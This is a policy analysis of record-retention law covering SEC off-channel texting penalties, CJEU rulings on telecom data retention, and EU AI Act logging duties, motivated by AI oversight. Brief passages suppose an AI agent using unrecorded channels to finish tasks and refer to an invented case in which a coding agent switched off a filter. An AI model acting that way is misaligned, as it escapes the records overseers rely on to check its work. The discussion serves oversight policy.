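Under Gensler, the SEC justified the campaign by saying that record-keeping is essential to investor protection and well-functioning markets. Regulators also argue that off-channel messages are often impossible to recover and that losing them can impede investigations, as Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul* reported. If the SEC had to prove that a missing message concealed some other offence, the firms with the most to hide would benefit most from losing their messages. Penalizing firms for failing to keep the messages, whatever they contained, removes that incentive.

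In September 2024 Peirce and fellow commissioner Mark Uyeda dissented from a settlement with Qatalyst Partners, a firm that had been working to address off-channel messages for at least sixteen years. They wrote that firms did not appear to have "an achievable path to compliance". Their objection is most convincing as a criticism of the size of the penalties. Firms need some reason to keep messages that might embarrass them, but that need alone makes it hard to justify a $50 million fine when a firm has made a serious effort to comply and some employees texted anyway.

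Under Paul Atkins, who became chairman in April 2025, the SEC went further and disowned the campaign. In its April 2026 statement, it said that the cases had "identified no direct investor harm" and had produced no benefit for investors. The first claim does not rule out harm, because investigators cannot identify harm in texts that employees have deleted. The second depends on how much misconduct the campaign deterred, which nobody has measured.

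In a pending case, the SEC accuses former representatives of Arete Wealth Management of steering clients into an oil and gas investment that turned out to be a fraud, and of texting to hide this from the firm. On 27 February 2026, a federal judge in Illinois let the record-keeping charge against the firm proceed, along with the charge that the representatives had aided the violation. The judge dismissed a separate theory that hiding their conduct in texts was itself securities fraud. None of the surviving allegations has gone to trial.

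### The industry's case against the rule

In October 2025, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), the main trade association for brokers and investment banks, asked the SEC to rewrite the rule. SIFMA's first complaint in *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers* (2025) is strict liability, meaning that a firm breaks the rule whenever it fails to keep a required message, however hard it tried. SIFMA says that the SEC gave no credit for good-faith efforts to prevent off-channel messages. Atom's settlement shows that the SEC did give credit for coming forward, but that is separate from credit for trying to prevent the messages.

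SIFMA proposes a safe harbour that would protect a firm from liability if it had established and maintained policies "reasonably designed" to keep the required messages. Losing messages would create no presumption that the policies were inadequate, so the SEC would have to prove a flaw in the firm's system, which is harder than proving that a message is missing. Firms that had worked on the problem for years would no longer face penalties for every lapse by an employee, but a firm could also defend itself with a well-written policy that its managers ignored. Much would depend on how strictly the SEC and the courts read "maintained".

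The second complaint is that the rule's scope is vague and has expanded. SIFMA argues that the rule originally covered formal written communications, while many of today's texts replace brief phone calls that nobody had to record. It wants to drop the phrase "business as such" and limit the duty to messages that substantively concern the securities business and are exchanged with customers and other firms or among registered staff. It would exclude emojis, scheduling messages, meeting transcripts and text entered into shared documents.

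The Arete judge was not persuaded by the vagueness argument. Choe and Patrone quote the opinion, which found it "difficult to imagine" what the phrase could mean except broker-dealer matters. The texts in that case were easy to classify because they were about soliciting customers and raising money. The ruling therefore gives firms little help with messages that mix business and gossip, and other courts need not follow it.

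One of SIFMA's exclusions could recreate the problem the campaign exposed. If firms did not have to keep text typed into a shared document, two traders could discuss a deal in the document's comments instead of on WhatsApp. Firms would still have to supervise their staff, but they could decide what to review and retain.

SIFMA would also exclude all inputs to AI tools and all their outputs, because these are not communications between natural persons. For a broker this is partly reasonable, since a message an employee drafts with a chatbot and sends to a customer would still be covered. It is less reasonable if an AI agent communicates with customers directly. The same exclusion would leave an AI developer's usage log almost empty.

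SIFMA followed up in May 2026 with a letter on cost and volume, *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements*. Large firms reported keeping 28 million communications on a typical weekday. Storage costs ranged from $80,000 to about $37 million a year per firm, so even the lowest figure is sixteen times the SEC's estimate of $5,000 for an average broker. Of the firms surveyed, 44% had not permanently deleted messages they knew they did not have to keep, even where they had a policy for destroying documents. SIFMA attributes this to fear of enforcement, since keeping a worthless message costs little compared with the penalty for deleting a required one. As a result, firms and regulators have to search through a mass of low-value data.

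These figures come from what SIFMA itself calls small informal surveys, whose respondents stood to gain from a narrower rule. SIFMA also miscalculates when it says that large firms may keep over a trillion communications a year, since 28 million a day over about 250 working days is 7 billion. That is still a lot of messages, and the claim about over-retention is plausible because the rule penalizes firms for deleting too much but never for keeping too much.

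In May 2026, the Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents investment funds, and the Investment Adviser Association also called for a safe harbour, but under the separate record-keeping rule for investment advisers (ICI, *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century*, 2026). They added that large archives create privacy and cybersecurity risks that could harm the investors the rule is meant to protect.

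### What has changed since 2025

The SEC has brought no new batch of off-channel settlements since January 2025, but it has not abandoned the rule. It kept the record-keeping charge against Arete when it amended its complaint in April 2025, and it defended the older settlements in court.

FINRA has also continued to fine brokers. In October 2025 it fined Ally Invest $850,000 after the firm lost more than 22 million business messages to technical errors and so couldn't fully answer document requests, as InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs* reported. In January 2026 it fined Benjamin F. Edwards & Co. $750,000 for an off-channel violation. These fines are far smaller than the SEC's largest, but they still make it risky for brokers to ignore the rule.

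In July 2026 the SEC put two record-keeping proposals on its regulatory agenda, both labelled "deregulatory". One would clarify or perhaps remove the phrase "business as such" in Rule 17a-4, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). The other would amend the advisers' rule to address which electronic communications advisers must keep, the burden of doing so, and changes in technology, according to Securities Law Blog's *The SEC'S 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

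The SEC scheduled both for October 2026 but had published neither by early December, so nobody outside the agency knows whether it will adopt SIFMA's safe harbour or its exclusion for AI tools. The delay may mean little, since a proposal on executive pay was due the same month and the SEC issued it only in mid-November, as Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures* reported. After publishing a proposal, the SEC normally has to take public comments and vote again before the rule changes, and the existing rule applies until then.

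### Where unrecorded AI use could go

In these cases, records were missing because firms discarded them, a technical error lost them or, most often in the recent campaign, employees did business where nobody was recording it. WORM storage prevents changes to archived messages, but it cannot preserve messages that never enter the archive. The cases were not about someone secretly rewriting an archived message. WORM storage may deserve some credit for that, but successful tampering would also be hard to discover.

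At an AI developer, the equivalent of the trader's private phone might be a copy of a model on a research server, a testing tool that bypasses the usual interface, or an engineer's personal account on a rival's chatbot. People would not need a bad motive to use them. Traders texted because their customers did, and an engineer in a hurry will use whatever works fastest. An AI agent might do the same to finish a task quickly.

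The developer runs its models on computers it owns or rents, so it can record calls there, whichever tool the caller uses. A bank cannot do the same on WhatsApp's servers. If the developer recorded calls to every copy of the model, the records would cover the research server and the testing tool, but not the rival's chatbot.

But gaps in AI logs would be harder for outsiders to find. A text between a broker and a customer exists on two phones, and the SEC can ask the customer for a copy. The SEC also investigates brokers constantly, and the gaps at the five banks and at Atom came to light because it had asked for messages in other investigations. When a subagent changes a training configuration, usually no customer has a second copy of the record, and few AI developers face regular demands for their internal records. An AI regulator that waited for other investigations to reveal missing entries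 could wait a long time, so it would need [some way of testing whether a log is complete](#).

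## Why did the EU's top court strike down telecom data retention, and what does it allow now?

In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's top court, struck down the Data Retention Directive, largely because it made companies keep records about practically everyone in case the police later wanted some of them. That objection is more basic than those of Rule 17a-4's American critics, who mostly complain about the rule's cost, its vagueness and the size of the fines. In later judgments, the CJEU has decided case by case which communications data a law may make companies keep and for what purpose.

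### What telecom companies had to keep

Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002, telecom companies must erase or anonymise traffic data (records of who communicated with whom, when and how) once they no longer need the data to carry a communication or send a bill. Member states may make exceptions to protect national security or fight crime, including by requiring companies to keep data for a limited period.

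Several countries already had such laws when, after the London bombings of July 2005, EU governments called for common rules. The EU adopted Directive 2006/24/EC, the Data Retention Directive, in March 2006. It applied to companies that offered telephone or internet services to the public. The CJEU's *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) lists the data they had to keep:

- the source of a communication, such as the caller's number, name and address, or the IP address that identified an internet connection;
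- its destination;
- its date, time and duration;
- the type of service;
- the equipment, such as the handset's identification number;
- the location of a mobile phone.

The directive also covered unanswered calls if the company stored or logged them. A company had to keep only data that it already generated or processed in running its service. Unlike a broker, which must prepare an order memorandum, it did not have to create new records. The directive excluded content, meaning what people said or wrote and what they looked at online.

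Each member state chose a retention period of six months to two years from the date of the communication. When that period ended, companies had to destroy the data, except any that authorities had obtained and preserved. Rule 17a-4, by contrast, sets only minimum periods.

The data could reveal a lot even without the content of calls. Suppose a woman in Vienna calls a fertility clinic on a Monday morning, speaks for eleven minutes and then calls her sister. Two weeks later she makes a call through a mast next to the clinic. The records contain none of her words, but anyone who reads them can make a good guess at what is happening. A year of records would probably also show where she lives, where she works and who her closest friends are.

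### *Digital Rights Ireland*, step by step

The campaign group Digital Rights Ireland sued the Irish government. In Austria, the regional government of Carinthia and more than 11,000 individuals challenged the national law that implemented the directive. Courts in both countries asked the CJEU whether the directive was valid, and it ruled on both cases together on 8 April 2014.

The court tested the directive against Articles 7 and 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protect private life and personal data. A law may limit these rights only if it respects their essence, pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate, meaning that it is suited to its aim and goes no further than necessary.

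The CJEU found that the directive interfered with privacy both by making companies keep the data and by letting the authorities access them. It did not matter whether the data were sensitive or whether anyone had been inconvenienced, so keeping a person's records for two years was an interference even if nobody read them. The court called the interference "particularly serious" because the data, taken together, could show people's habits, movements and relationships, and because keeping and using the data without telling people was likely to make them feel constantly watched.

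A law that destroys the essence of a right is invalid, however useful it is. The directive passed this test because it did not let the authorities learn the content of communications, which left the essence of privacy intact, and because it required some basic security, which did the same for data protection. A log of employees' prompts and a model's answers would contain content, so its defenders could not make the same argument about privacy.

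The directive also had a legitimate aim, which was to help the authorities investigate serious crime, including terrorism, and so protect public security. The court added that the Charter gives everyone a right to security as well as to liberty.

Next the court asked whether retention was suited to that aim. Some of the Austrian applicants and the Portuguese government pointed out that people could communicate anonymously or use services the directive did not cover. The court accepted that this made retention less effective but thought the data still gave investigators extra chances to solve serious crimes. Traders who moved to WhatsApp left a similar gap in brokers' archives, but nobody concluded that the remaining records were useless.

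The interference was so serious that the court gave the EU's lawmakers little discretion and allowed only what was strictly necessary. The directive failed that test in several ways.

The court's main objection to the directive's coverage was that it included practically the whole European population, even people without a remote link to serious crime. The directive made no exception for communications under professional secrecy, such as a client's calls to a lawyer. It also did not require any connection between the data and a threat, or limit retention to a particular period, area or group of people.

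The directive set almost no rules on access to the retained data. It left each country to define serious crime and decide how its authorities would obtain the data. It did not limit how many officials could see the data or restrict its later use to precisely defined serious offences. Above all, it did not require a court or an independent body to review a reasoned request before the authorities got access.

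The retention period had a similar problem. Every kind of data had to be kept for at least six months, regardless of how useful it might be to an investigation. Countries could choose any period up to two years without justifying the choice by objective criteria.

The court also found the security rules too weak for such a large and sensitive store of data. Companies could consider cost when choosing their level of protection. They could also store the data outside the EU, where an independent authority could not fully supervise them under EU law. The directive told member states to ensure that companies destroyed the data when the retention period ended, but the court held that it did not ensure "irreversible destruction".

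The court found that the directive violated Articles 7 and 8, so it did not decide whether the directive also violated freedom of expression. It declared the whole directive invalid from the day it had entered into force.

### From one judgment to a graduated system

The judgment listed so many faults that it was unclear which ones made the directive invalid. It could be read as ruling out any law that made companies keep everyone's data to fight crime, or as allowing such a law if it also had strict access rules, well-justified retention periods and good security. The difference mattered because the court had struck down only the EU directive, and most member states kept their own retention laws.

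On 21 December 2016, in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson*, the court adopted the stricter reading. It held that the ePrivacy Directive applied to national retention laws and that the directive prohibited general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime. In a 2021 opinion, Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona counted this judgment and *Digital Rights Ireland* among the most important milestones in the case law. An Advocate General is a member of the court who proposes a solution to a case before the judges decide it.

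The court did allow targeted retention to fight serious crime. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2025) explain in *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* that a law must limit which kinds of data, means of communication and people it covers, and for how long. Companies must protect the data especially well, keep them in the EU and irreversibly destroy them when the retention period ends. A court or independent body must review the authorities' request before they get access. The authorities must also tell the people concerned once doing so would no longer harm the investigation.

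In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), the court began to separate less revealing data from the rest. Spanish police wanted to identify the owners of SIM cards activated in a stolen phone. The court allowed police to obtain names and addresses even for crimes that were not serious, because this data would reveal little about the owners' private lives.

*La Quadrature du Net I*, the judgment of 6 October 2020, turned this into a general scale in which the more a measure reveals about people, the more important its aim must be. National security ranks highest. If a country faces a genuine threat to it, present or foreseeable, the government may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. The court intended this as an exception, so a government cannot use such orders to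 run a permanent system.

The court treated IP addresses separately, as they may be the only clue to who committed an offence online. It allowed companies to keep everyone's source IP addresses, those from which people connect, to help fight serious crime. It also allowed general retention of civil identity data, such as names, to help fight any crime (Berthélémy and Lund, 2026, *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*).

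The scale also governs later use, so the authorities may use retained data only for the original aim or a more important one. If a government orders companies to keep everyone's location data for three months because of a terrorist threat, the police cannot obtain any of it to investigate an armed robbery. But if companies kept data to fight serious crime, the authorities could use it to deal with a terrorist threat.

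In its judgment, the court treated automated searches of everyone's data as a further intrusion and allowed them only for national security. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, by Mildebrath and González Vidal, lists the conditions. The search must be temporary and open to effective review. The search criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and set in advance rather than learned by the system as it runs. A person must check every match, and the authority must publish general information about the search.

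Governments kept testing these limits. In 2015, a court sentenced Graham Dwyer to life imprisonment for murder after a trial in which Ireland used phone data as evidence. Dwyer challenged that evidence. The seriousness of the crime favoured the governments' case for retention, but the CJEU upheld the ban on general retention on 5 April 2022, as Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU reaffirms prohibition of general and indiscriminate retention* reported.

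Germany tried a shorter period than the two years the directive had allowed. In *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v SpaceNet AG and Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2022), two internet companies challenged a German law that would have required them to keep data for four or ten weeks. According to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool*, a collection by a network of European digital-rights groups, the court found even these periods unlawful. A shorter period limits how much the data reveals about each person, but companies would still be keeping data on people with no link to a crime.

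### An exception for IP addresses

The next major case came from France and concerned illegal file-sharing. When a copyright owner noticed somebody sharing a film, it reported the IP address to Hadopi, the French anti-piracy authority. Hadopi then asked the internet provider for the customer's name and contact details. It sent two warnings and could start legal action after a third violation. None of this was serious crime, so the system seemed unlawful under the 2020 judgment.

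In *La Quadrature du Net II*, decided on 30 April 2024, the court held that keeping IP addresses is not always a serious interference with privacy, because an address on its own may reveal little about its user. The danger comes from combining it with other data, such as a record of the websites that person visited. Companies may therefore keep everyone's IP addresses to help fight ordinary crime if the law requires a "genuinely watertight separation" between the different kinds of data and someone regularly checks that the separation works. The authorities may sometimes also match an address to a name without prior approval from a court.

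This was new because the judges based their view of how serious the interference was partly on the design of the storage system. Until then, they had mainly considered the kind of data, the number of people affected and the aim. Academics disagree about how far the change goes. In the title of a comment, *A 'necessary and limited development' of the data retention case law*, Robinson asks whether the judgment is a limited development or the start of "death by a thousand cuts". Others doubt that the court gave enough weight to the authorities' ability to combine data after receiving them.

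The table sets out the resulting system, mainly as Mildebrath and González Vidal and Berthélémy and Lund describe it.

| Data that companies may have to keep | Whose data | Aim that can justify it | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | Everyone's | National security, against a genuine threat that is present or foreseeable | Strict time limit; effective review by a court or independent body; protection against abuse |
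| Traffic and location data | Only those that meet objective criteria, such as an area or group of people | Serious crime or serious threats to public security | Limits on data, services and period; high security; storage in the EU; irreversible destruction; prior review of access |
| Traffic and location data that a company already holds | Those that a preservation order covers | Serious crime or a more important aim | A specific order; separate conditions for access |
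| Source IP addresses | Everyone's | Serious crime or a more important aim | No longer than strictly necessary |
| Source IP addresses in strictly separate storage | Everyone's | Any crime | Watertight separation from other data; regular checks of the separation |
| Names, addresses and other civil identity data | Everyone's | Any crime | Fewer limits, because these data alone reveal little about private life |

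### How governments used the exceptions

The rules leave governments plenty of options, and several have applied the exceptions so broadly that the result looks much like general retention.

France justifies data retention on national security grounds. According to the scholar Landerer, cited by Mildebrath and González Vidal, French authorities have affirmed a continuous threat since 1994, so an emergency measure has become the normal rule. France's highest administrative and criminal courts accepted this, but lawyers still dispute whether it complies with EU law. Berthélémy and Lund describe retention for national security as permanent in practice in both France and Denmark.

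Belgium's law targets retention geographically, requiring companies to keep data from areas that meet set criteria. But Berthélémy and Lund say these areas cover almost the entire country. If so, the law satisfies the wording of the judgments while preserving most of the retention they ruled out. Other authorities have argued that their laws are targeted because the laws limit how long data is kept. EU bodies for judicial cooperation reject that view, and the *SpaceNet* judgment also makes it hard to defend.

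These examples show a weakness in a test based on criteria. A government can set a crime-rate threshold so low that every district exceeds it, or renew a threat assessment every year. The court can strike down such a law only after someone challenges it, and a judgment may take several years, during which companies go on keeping the data.

### The Opinion of September 2026

Belgium's 2022 data retention law gave the CJEU another chance to reconsider the issue. Two earlier Belgian laws had been struck down after the judgments of 2014 and 2020. Five groups challenged the new law in the Belgian Constitutional Court, which upheld most of it, including the geographical targeting. The court asked the CJEU only about provisions on fraud, malicious use of networks and network security. MLex (2026) reported that these provisions require telecom companies to keep user data for 12 months.

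On 3 September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his Opinion in this case, C-661/24, *Académie Fiscale and Others*. He proposed extending the court's judgment in *La Quadrature du Net II* from IP addresses to all traffic and location data. He had also argued for the court's change of direction in that judgment.

One practical reason he gave was that companies may have to keep several overlapping stores of the same kind of data, because each aim has its own rules to protect privacy. They may need one store for national security, another for serious crime and a third for ordinary crime. Berthélémy and Lund report that Szpunar thought this burdened companies and raised the risk of breaches and misuse.

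According to the CJEU press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would let national law require general retention of traffic and location data for any purpose that the ePrivacy Directive recognises, including fighting ordinary crime. Companies would have to separate the categories of data so thoroughly that nobody could use them together at any time during the retention period, or draw precise conclusions about users' private lives. Retention would still have to stay within what is strictly necessary.

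The Belgian law fails even this more permissive test. It covers a very broad set of data but does not require genuine separation. In some circumstances it lets companies decide which data they need to keep and extend the retention period. Szpunar therefore found it too unclear, with too few safeguards. He also said a national court may not keep an incompatible law in force temporarily, because only the CJEU can limit the temporal effects of its rulings.

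The law firm Matheson's *AG Opinion flags new data retention compliance risks for Irish telecoms* describes the change as a move from asking only what data companies keep to also asking how they keep it. Irish law, for example, requires security measures and limits access, but it does not expressly require companies to separate categories of data. Ireland might have to amend the law if the court followed Szpunar's opinion.

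His proposal is easier to defend for IP addresses than for location data. A list of which customer had which IP address at a given time does not show what the customer did online. Storing location data separately from call records does little to protect privacy, because a year of a phone's locations is enough to show where its owner sleeps, works and worships. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, had already warned that the court's reasoning on IP addresses could not justify wider retention of more revealing data.

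Investigators usually want to know who called whom, when and from where, which requires joining the separated categories of data. If the separation prevents this, general retention loses much of its value to them. If the authorities can join the data after making a request, the protection depends on the rules for access. It is unclear from the press release how Szpunar would resolve this.

His Opinion does not bind the judges, who began deliberating after he gave it. The case was still pending on 20 November 2026, when Berthélémy and Lund published their piece urging the court not to follow him. Until the judges decide, the rules in the table still apply.

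### Can strict access rules make up for broad retention?

Many EU governments think a law should let companies keep data on everyone and protect privacy by controlling who can access it. The fullest recent account of their argument is the Council of the EU's *Presidency Outcome Paper* (2025), which Denmark prepared from a meeting of member states and written comments by fifteen of them.

Their main argument is that nobody knows in advance who will commit a crime, or when or where. A law that targets people with criminal records would miss first offenders and people convicted abroad. If the law targeted high-crime areas instead, it would miss a murder in a remote village, and victims there would get less protection than victims in a city. Fraud often has no clear location. Offenders could also use someone else's identity or move to an area outside the scheme.

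Some governments fear that targeted retention would be unfair. Keeping data only on certain groups or neighbourhoods could discriminate against them and treat innocent residents as suspects, whereas general retention treats everyone alike. Governments also point out that the data can clear a suspect, and that it may be almost the only evidence of some online crimes, such as sharing images of child abuse.

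There are also technical objections to targeted retention. Mobile networks do not follow the boundaries of police districts, and companies say it would be difficult and expensive to keep data from only some areas. Estonia has called targeted retention impractical.

Civil-liberties groups prefer quick freeze, the EU's name for preservation orders. Governments consider it a useful addition to data retention but not a replacement, because the data may not exist when an order arrives. A company that sells unlimited calls has no billing reason to record each one, and other companies delete their records after days or weeks.

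Governments therefore propose to vary the retention period by type of data, tighten security and require a court or independent body to approve access to the more sensitive data. Some governments want general retention outright.

The court treats retaining data and accessing it as separate interferences with a person's rights, so a rule about who may read the data later does not remove the interference caused by keeping it. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that the Meijers Committee, a group of legal experts, made this point against experts who wanted to target access instead of retention. According to EDRi's *Data Retention?*, Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona likewise considered it irrelevant in the German case that the law protected the data against misuse and unlawful access.

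Retained data also poses practical risks even if nobody ever reads it. EDRi stresses that a large store of communications data attracts cyberattacks, and requiring a court order for access does not stop a hacker. A later government could widen the grounds for access to data already collected. People may avoid calling a journalist or a clinic if they know that a company will keep a record of the call.

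In a report, the French Senate's law committee doubted some officials' claim that the judges do not understand police work, since about 20 member states had explained their practical needs to the court in its most important retention cases. The judges heard these arguments but were not persuaded. Robust figures on how much retention helps the police are scarce, so neither side can show how much a stricter rule would reduce security or a looser one would improve it.

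Access rules and limits on retention address different dangers. Prior approval by a judge can stop a police officer from looking up a former partner's calls, but it does much less to prevent data theft or the feeling of being watched. Limits on retention reduce those dangers, but some evidence is then permanently lost. The CJEU has so far held that good access rules cannot make general retention of traffic and location data lawful in criminal cases. Szpunar's proposal would make general retention acceptable by treating the retention itself as less intrusive if the data is kept under watertight separation. Because that separation is a condition on storage, not access, the proposal would not directly reverse the court's principle.

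### The Commission's plan for a new law

The EU has had no common retention law since 2014. Some member states require telecom companies to keep data for years, while others have no general duty. Police complain that evidence has often been deleted by the time they ask another country for it, and companies complain about following different rules in each market.

In 2023 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set up an expert group on access to data. The group recommended a harmonised law, and in 2025 the Commission ran two public consultations and began an impact assessment of whether and how the EU should act. It planned to finish the assessment in the first quarter of 2026 and, if the results favoured legislation, could propose a law by the end of June.

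The Commission had not published the assessment by July, according to González Vidal and Mildebrath's *Towards new EU data retention rules*. They considered the prospects for a proposal more uncertain than before because at least one influential member state had reservations. In late November, Berthélémy and Lund were still writing about the Commission's plans rather than a published proposal.

Most governments support a new law but disagree about its limits. Some accept those set out in the court's judgments, while others want the EU to reconsider what is necessary as technology and crime change. Most also want the law to exclude national security, which would leave them freer to decide on retention for that purpose. Germany's government used to favour quick freeze but has now proposed a national law requiring internet providers to keep IP addresses for three months.

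A new EU-wide data retention law would probably reach beyond telephone companies. About 97% of mobile messages now travel through internet services such as messaging apps, and most governments want the broadest possible coverage. Some suggested including cloud storage, gaming platforms, taxi services and car makers. The European Data Protection Board warned that a duty on every company that handles data could amount to mass surveillance. It supports an EU-wide law only if the law strictly follows the court's judgments.

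Some messaging services would also have to change how they work. Signal, for instance, hides the sender's identity from its own servers, so it lacks some of the data that a retention law might demand. The 2006 directive covered only data that companies already generated or processed, and Microsoft wants any new law to have a similar limit, but the Commission's experts want every service to keep at least enough data to identify its users.

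The judgment in the Belgian case may decide which kind of law the Commission can safely propose. If the judges accept Szpunar's reasoning, the Commission could build a general retention duty around separate databases. If they reject it, the Commission would have to rely, for most traffic and location data, on targeted retention, which many of the governments asking for a new law consider unworkable.

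## What must AI developers already keep?

AI developers already have to keep some records under EU and Californian law, and New York's rules take effect in January 2027. Nearly all of these records are documents about risk, such as safety plans and incident reports. The EU's AI Act also requires companies to keep raw logs, but only for a class of sensitive uses that excludes most of a developer's internal work.

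### Automatic logs for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes listed in an annex to the Act, such as choosing job applicants or identifying people by their faces. The company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service is its provider, and whoever uses it is its deployer. A developer that uses its own system would be both.

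*Article 12*, the European Commission's official text of the logging rule, requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people spot risks or substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider must decide which events are relevant and might leave out several of the twelve fields in the invented log entry.

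Article 12 covers what a system can record. Article 19, which Holistic AI reproduces, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance guide, gives the same six-month minimum for deployers under Article 26(6). Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

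Six months would not have been long enough in the invented case, because the minimum period for the 3 March entry would have ended two months before the tester noticed anything. A provider might have to keep the log longer if the system's purpose calls for it, but the provider itself initially decides whether it does.

Article 18 sets a much longer period, ten years, for the provider's technical documentation and the papers that show it followed the Act. These describe how the provider designed and tested the system, but they would not show what the system did on a given day.

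The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include software development, so a coding agent that prepares training data would not normally be high-risk. A tool that ranks the developer's job applicants probably would be. The Act could therefore require an AI company to keep logs of its recruiting software but let it discard every record of the agents that build its models. That is sensible for a law about discrimination and product safety, but the required logs would be of little use to someone investigating a damaged model.

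None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed purpose and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

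### A new power to order retention

The July 2026 regulation also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. With some exceptions, the office is now solely responsible for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It supervises a system's deployer only if the deployer is the provider or belongs to the same group of companies. An agent that a developer builds on its own model and uses internally fits this description almost exactly.

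The office may inspect a company remotely or on site. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records in any medium, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order a company to keep all data and documents the office considers necessary to assess whether the company is following the Act.

This resembles a preservation order, but its wording does not limit it to existing data. The office could arguably order a developer to keep future logs too, which would amount to a retention mandate for one company. However, the order must help the office check a duty under the Act, and few such duties would apply to an internal coding agent that is not high-risk. The right to enter premises also applies only within the EU, and the best-known developers do much of their work in the United States.

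The office can fine a company that disobeys. It has five years from an infringement, or from the end of a continuing one, to impose penalties, but the minimum retention period for logs under Article 19 is six months. Unless the office acts early, the company may lawfully delete the best evidence while the office can still pursue a case.

### Does the AI Act cover internal use at all?

Lawyers have not settled whether the EU AI Act applies to a system used only inside the company that built it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), by Matteo Pistillo of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviews the arguments on both sides. It treats the question as open but concludes that the Act can reasonably cover most internal systems.

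His best argument comes from the Act's definitions. The Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service in the EU, and the definition of putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives engineers in its Paris office an unreleased coding agent seems to do that. The Act also applies to deployers in the EU, and it defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their authority, with no exception for a company that uses its own system. The Act can also cover a company outside the EU if people in the EU use a system's output, which might include research results that an agent produces in California and sends to the Paris office.

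Pistillo makes a further argument with less confidence. The Act also covers providers that place a system "on the market", a term it defines broadly enough to include supplying a system for use in a commercial activity, even free of charge. The Commission's guidelines list a model used for internal processes as an example of one placed on the market. But few people would say that a company markets a tool by giving it to its own engineers, and Pistillo admits that this reading would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

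That difference matters because the Act applies to a general-purpose model only once the provider has placed it on the market. The Act's definition of such models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then. A developer could argue that its model is exempt until it is released.

Pistillo replies that companies seldom use a bare model internally. To be useful, the model needs tools, permissions and access to company code, which turn it into an AI system. Recital 97, one of the explanatory statements that precede the Act's articles, treats a model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo points out that the Act would otherwise cover internal systems built on weak, specialised models and exempt those built on the most capable ones.

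Under the same recital, however, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo puts this exemption in a footnote, but it may decide many cases. An agent that answers employees' questions about sales figures is probably exempt. An agent that prepares training data for the company's next product is harder to call inessential, because the product depends on its work.

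Developers could also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo thinks few agents that do AI research would qualify, because the exemption requires science to be the only purpose and another recital distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research.

He borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to draw the line between the two. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and has a separate category for research aimed at developing products or improving production. By analogy, planting a flaw in a model to see whether safety training removes it would be scientific research, while finding a way to get more work out of the company's chips would be product development.

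The analogy has limits. Pistillo acknowledges that some pure science is enormous, citing CERN's particle collider, so size is a poor test of whether work is pure science. Purpose is not much better, because a discovery made out of curiosity can end up in a commercial model the next year. A developer could also point to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which interprets scientific research broadly to include applied and privately funded work.

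Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system before its provider puts it on the market or into service. Pistillo reads this as covering work on an unfinished system, but not work that a system already in use does for its owner. On that reading, the new model in the invented case was exempt in March because it was still in training, but the coding agent that switched off the filter was not, because engineers were already using it.

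The argument that the Act covers internal systems is fairly strong when the developer has staff in the EU who use them. It is weaker for the models inside those systems and for work done entirely outside the EU. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended other parts of the Act's rules on scope and definitions but left these provisions unchanged, so the question remains unresolved.

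Even if the EU's courts accepted Pistillo's reading in full, the logging duty would still apply only to high-risk systems. For other systems, developers would mostly have to write more documents.

### Documents under the Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements for models. According to the European Commission, its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk". *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have signed the safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

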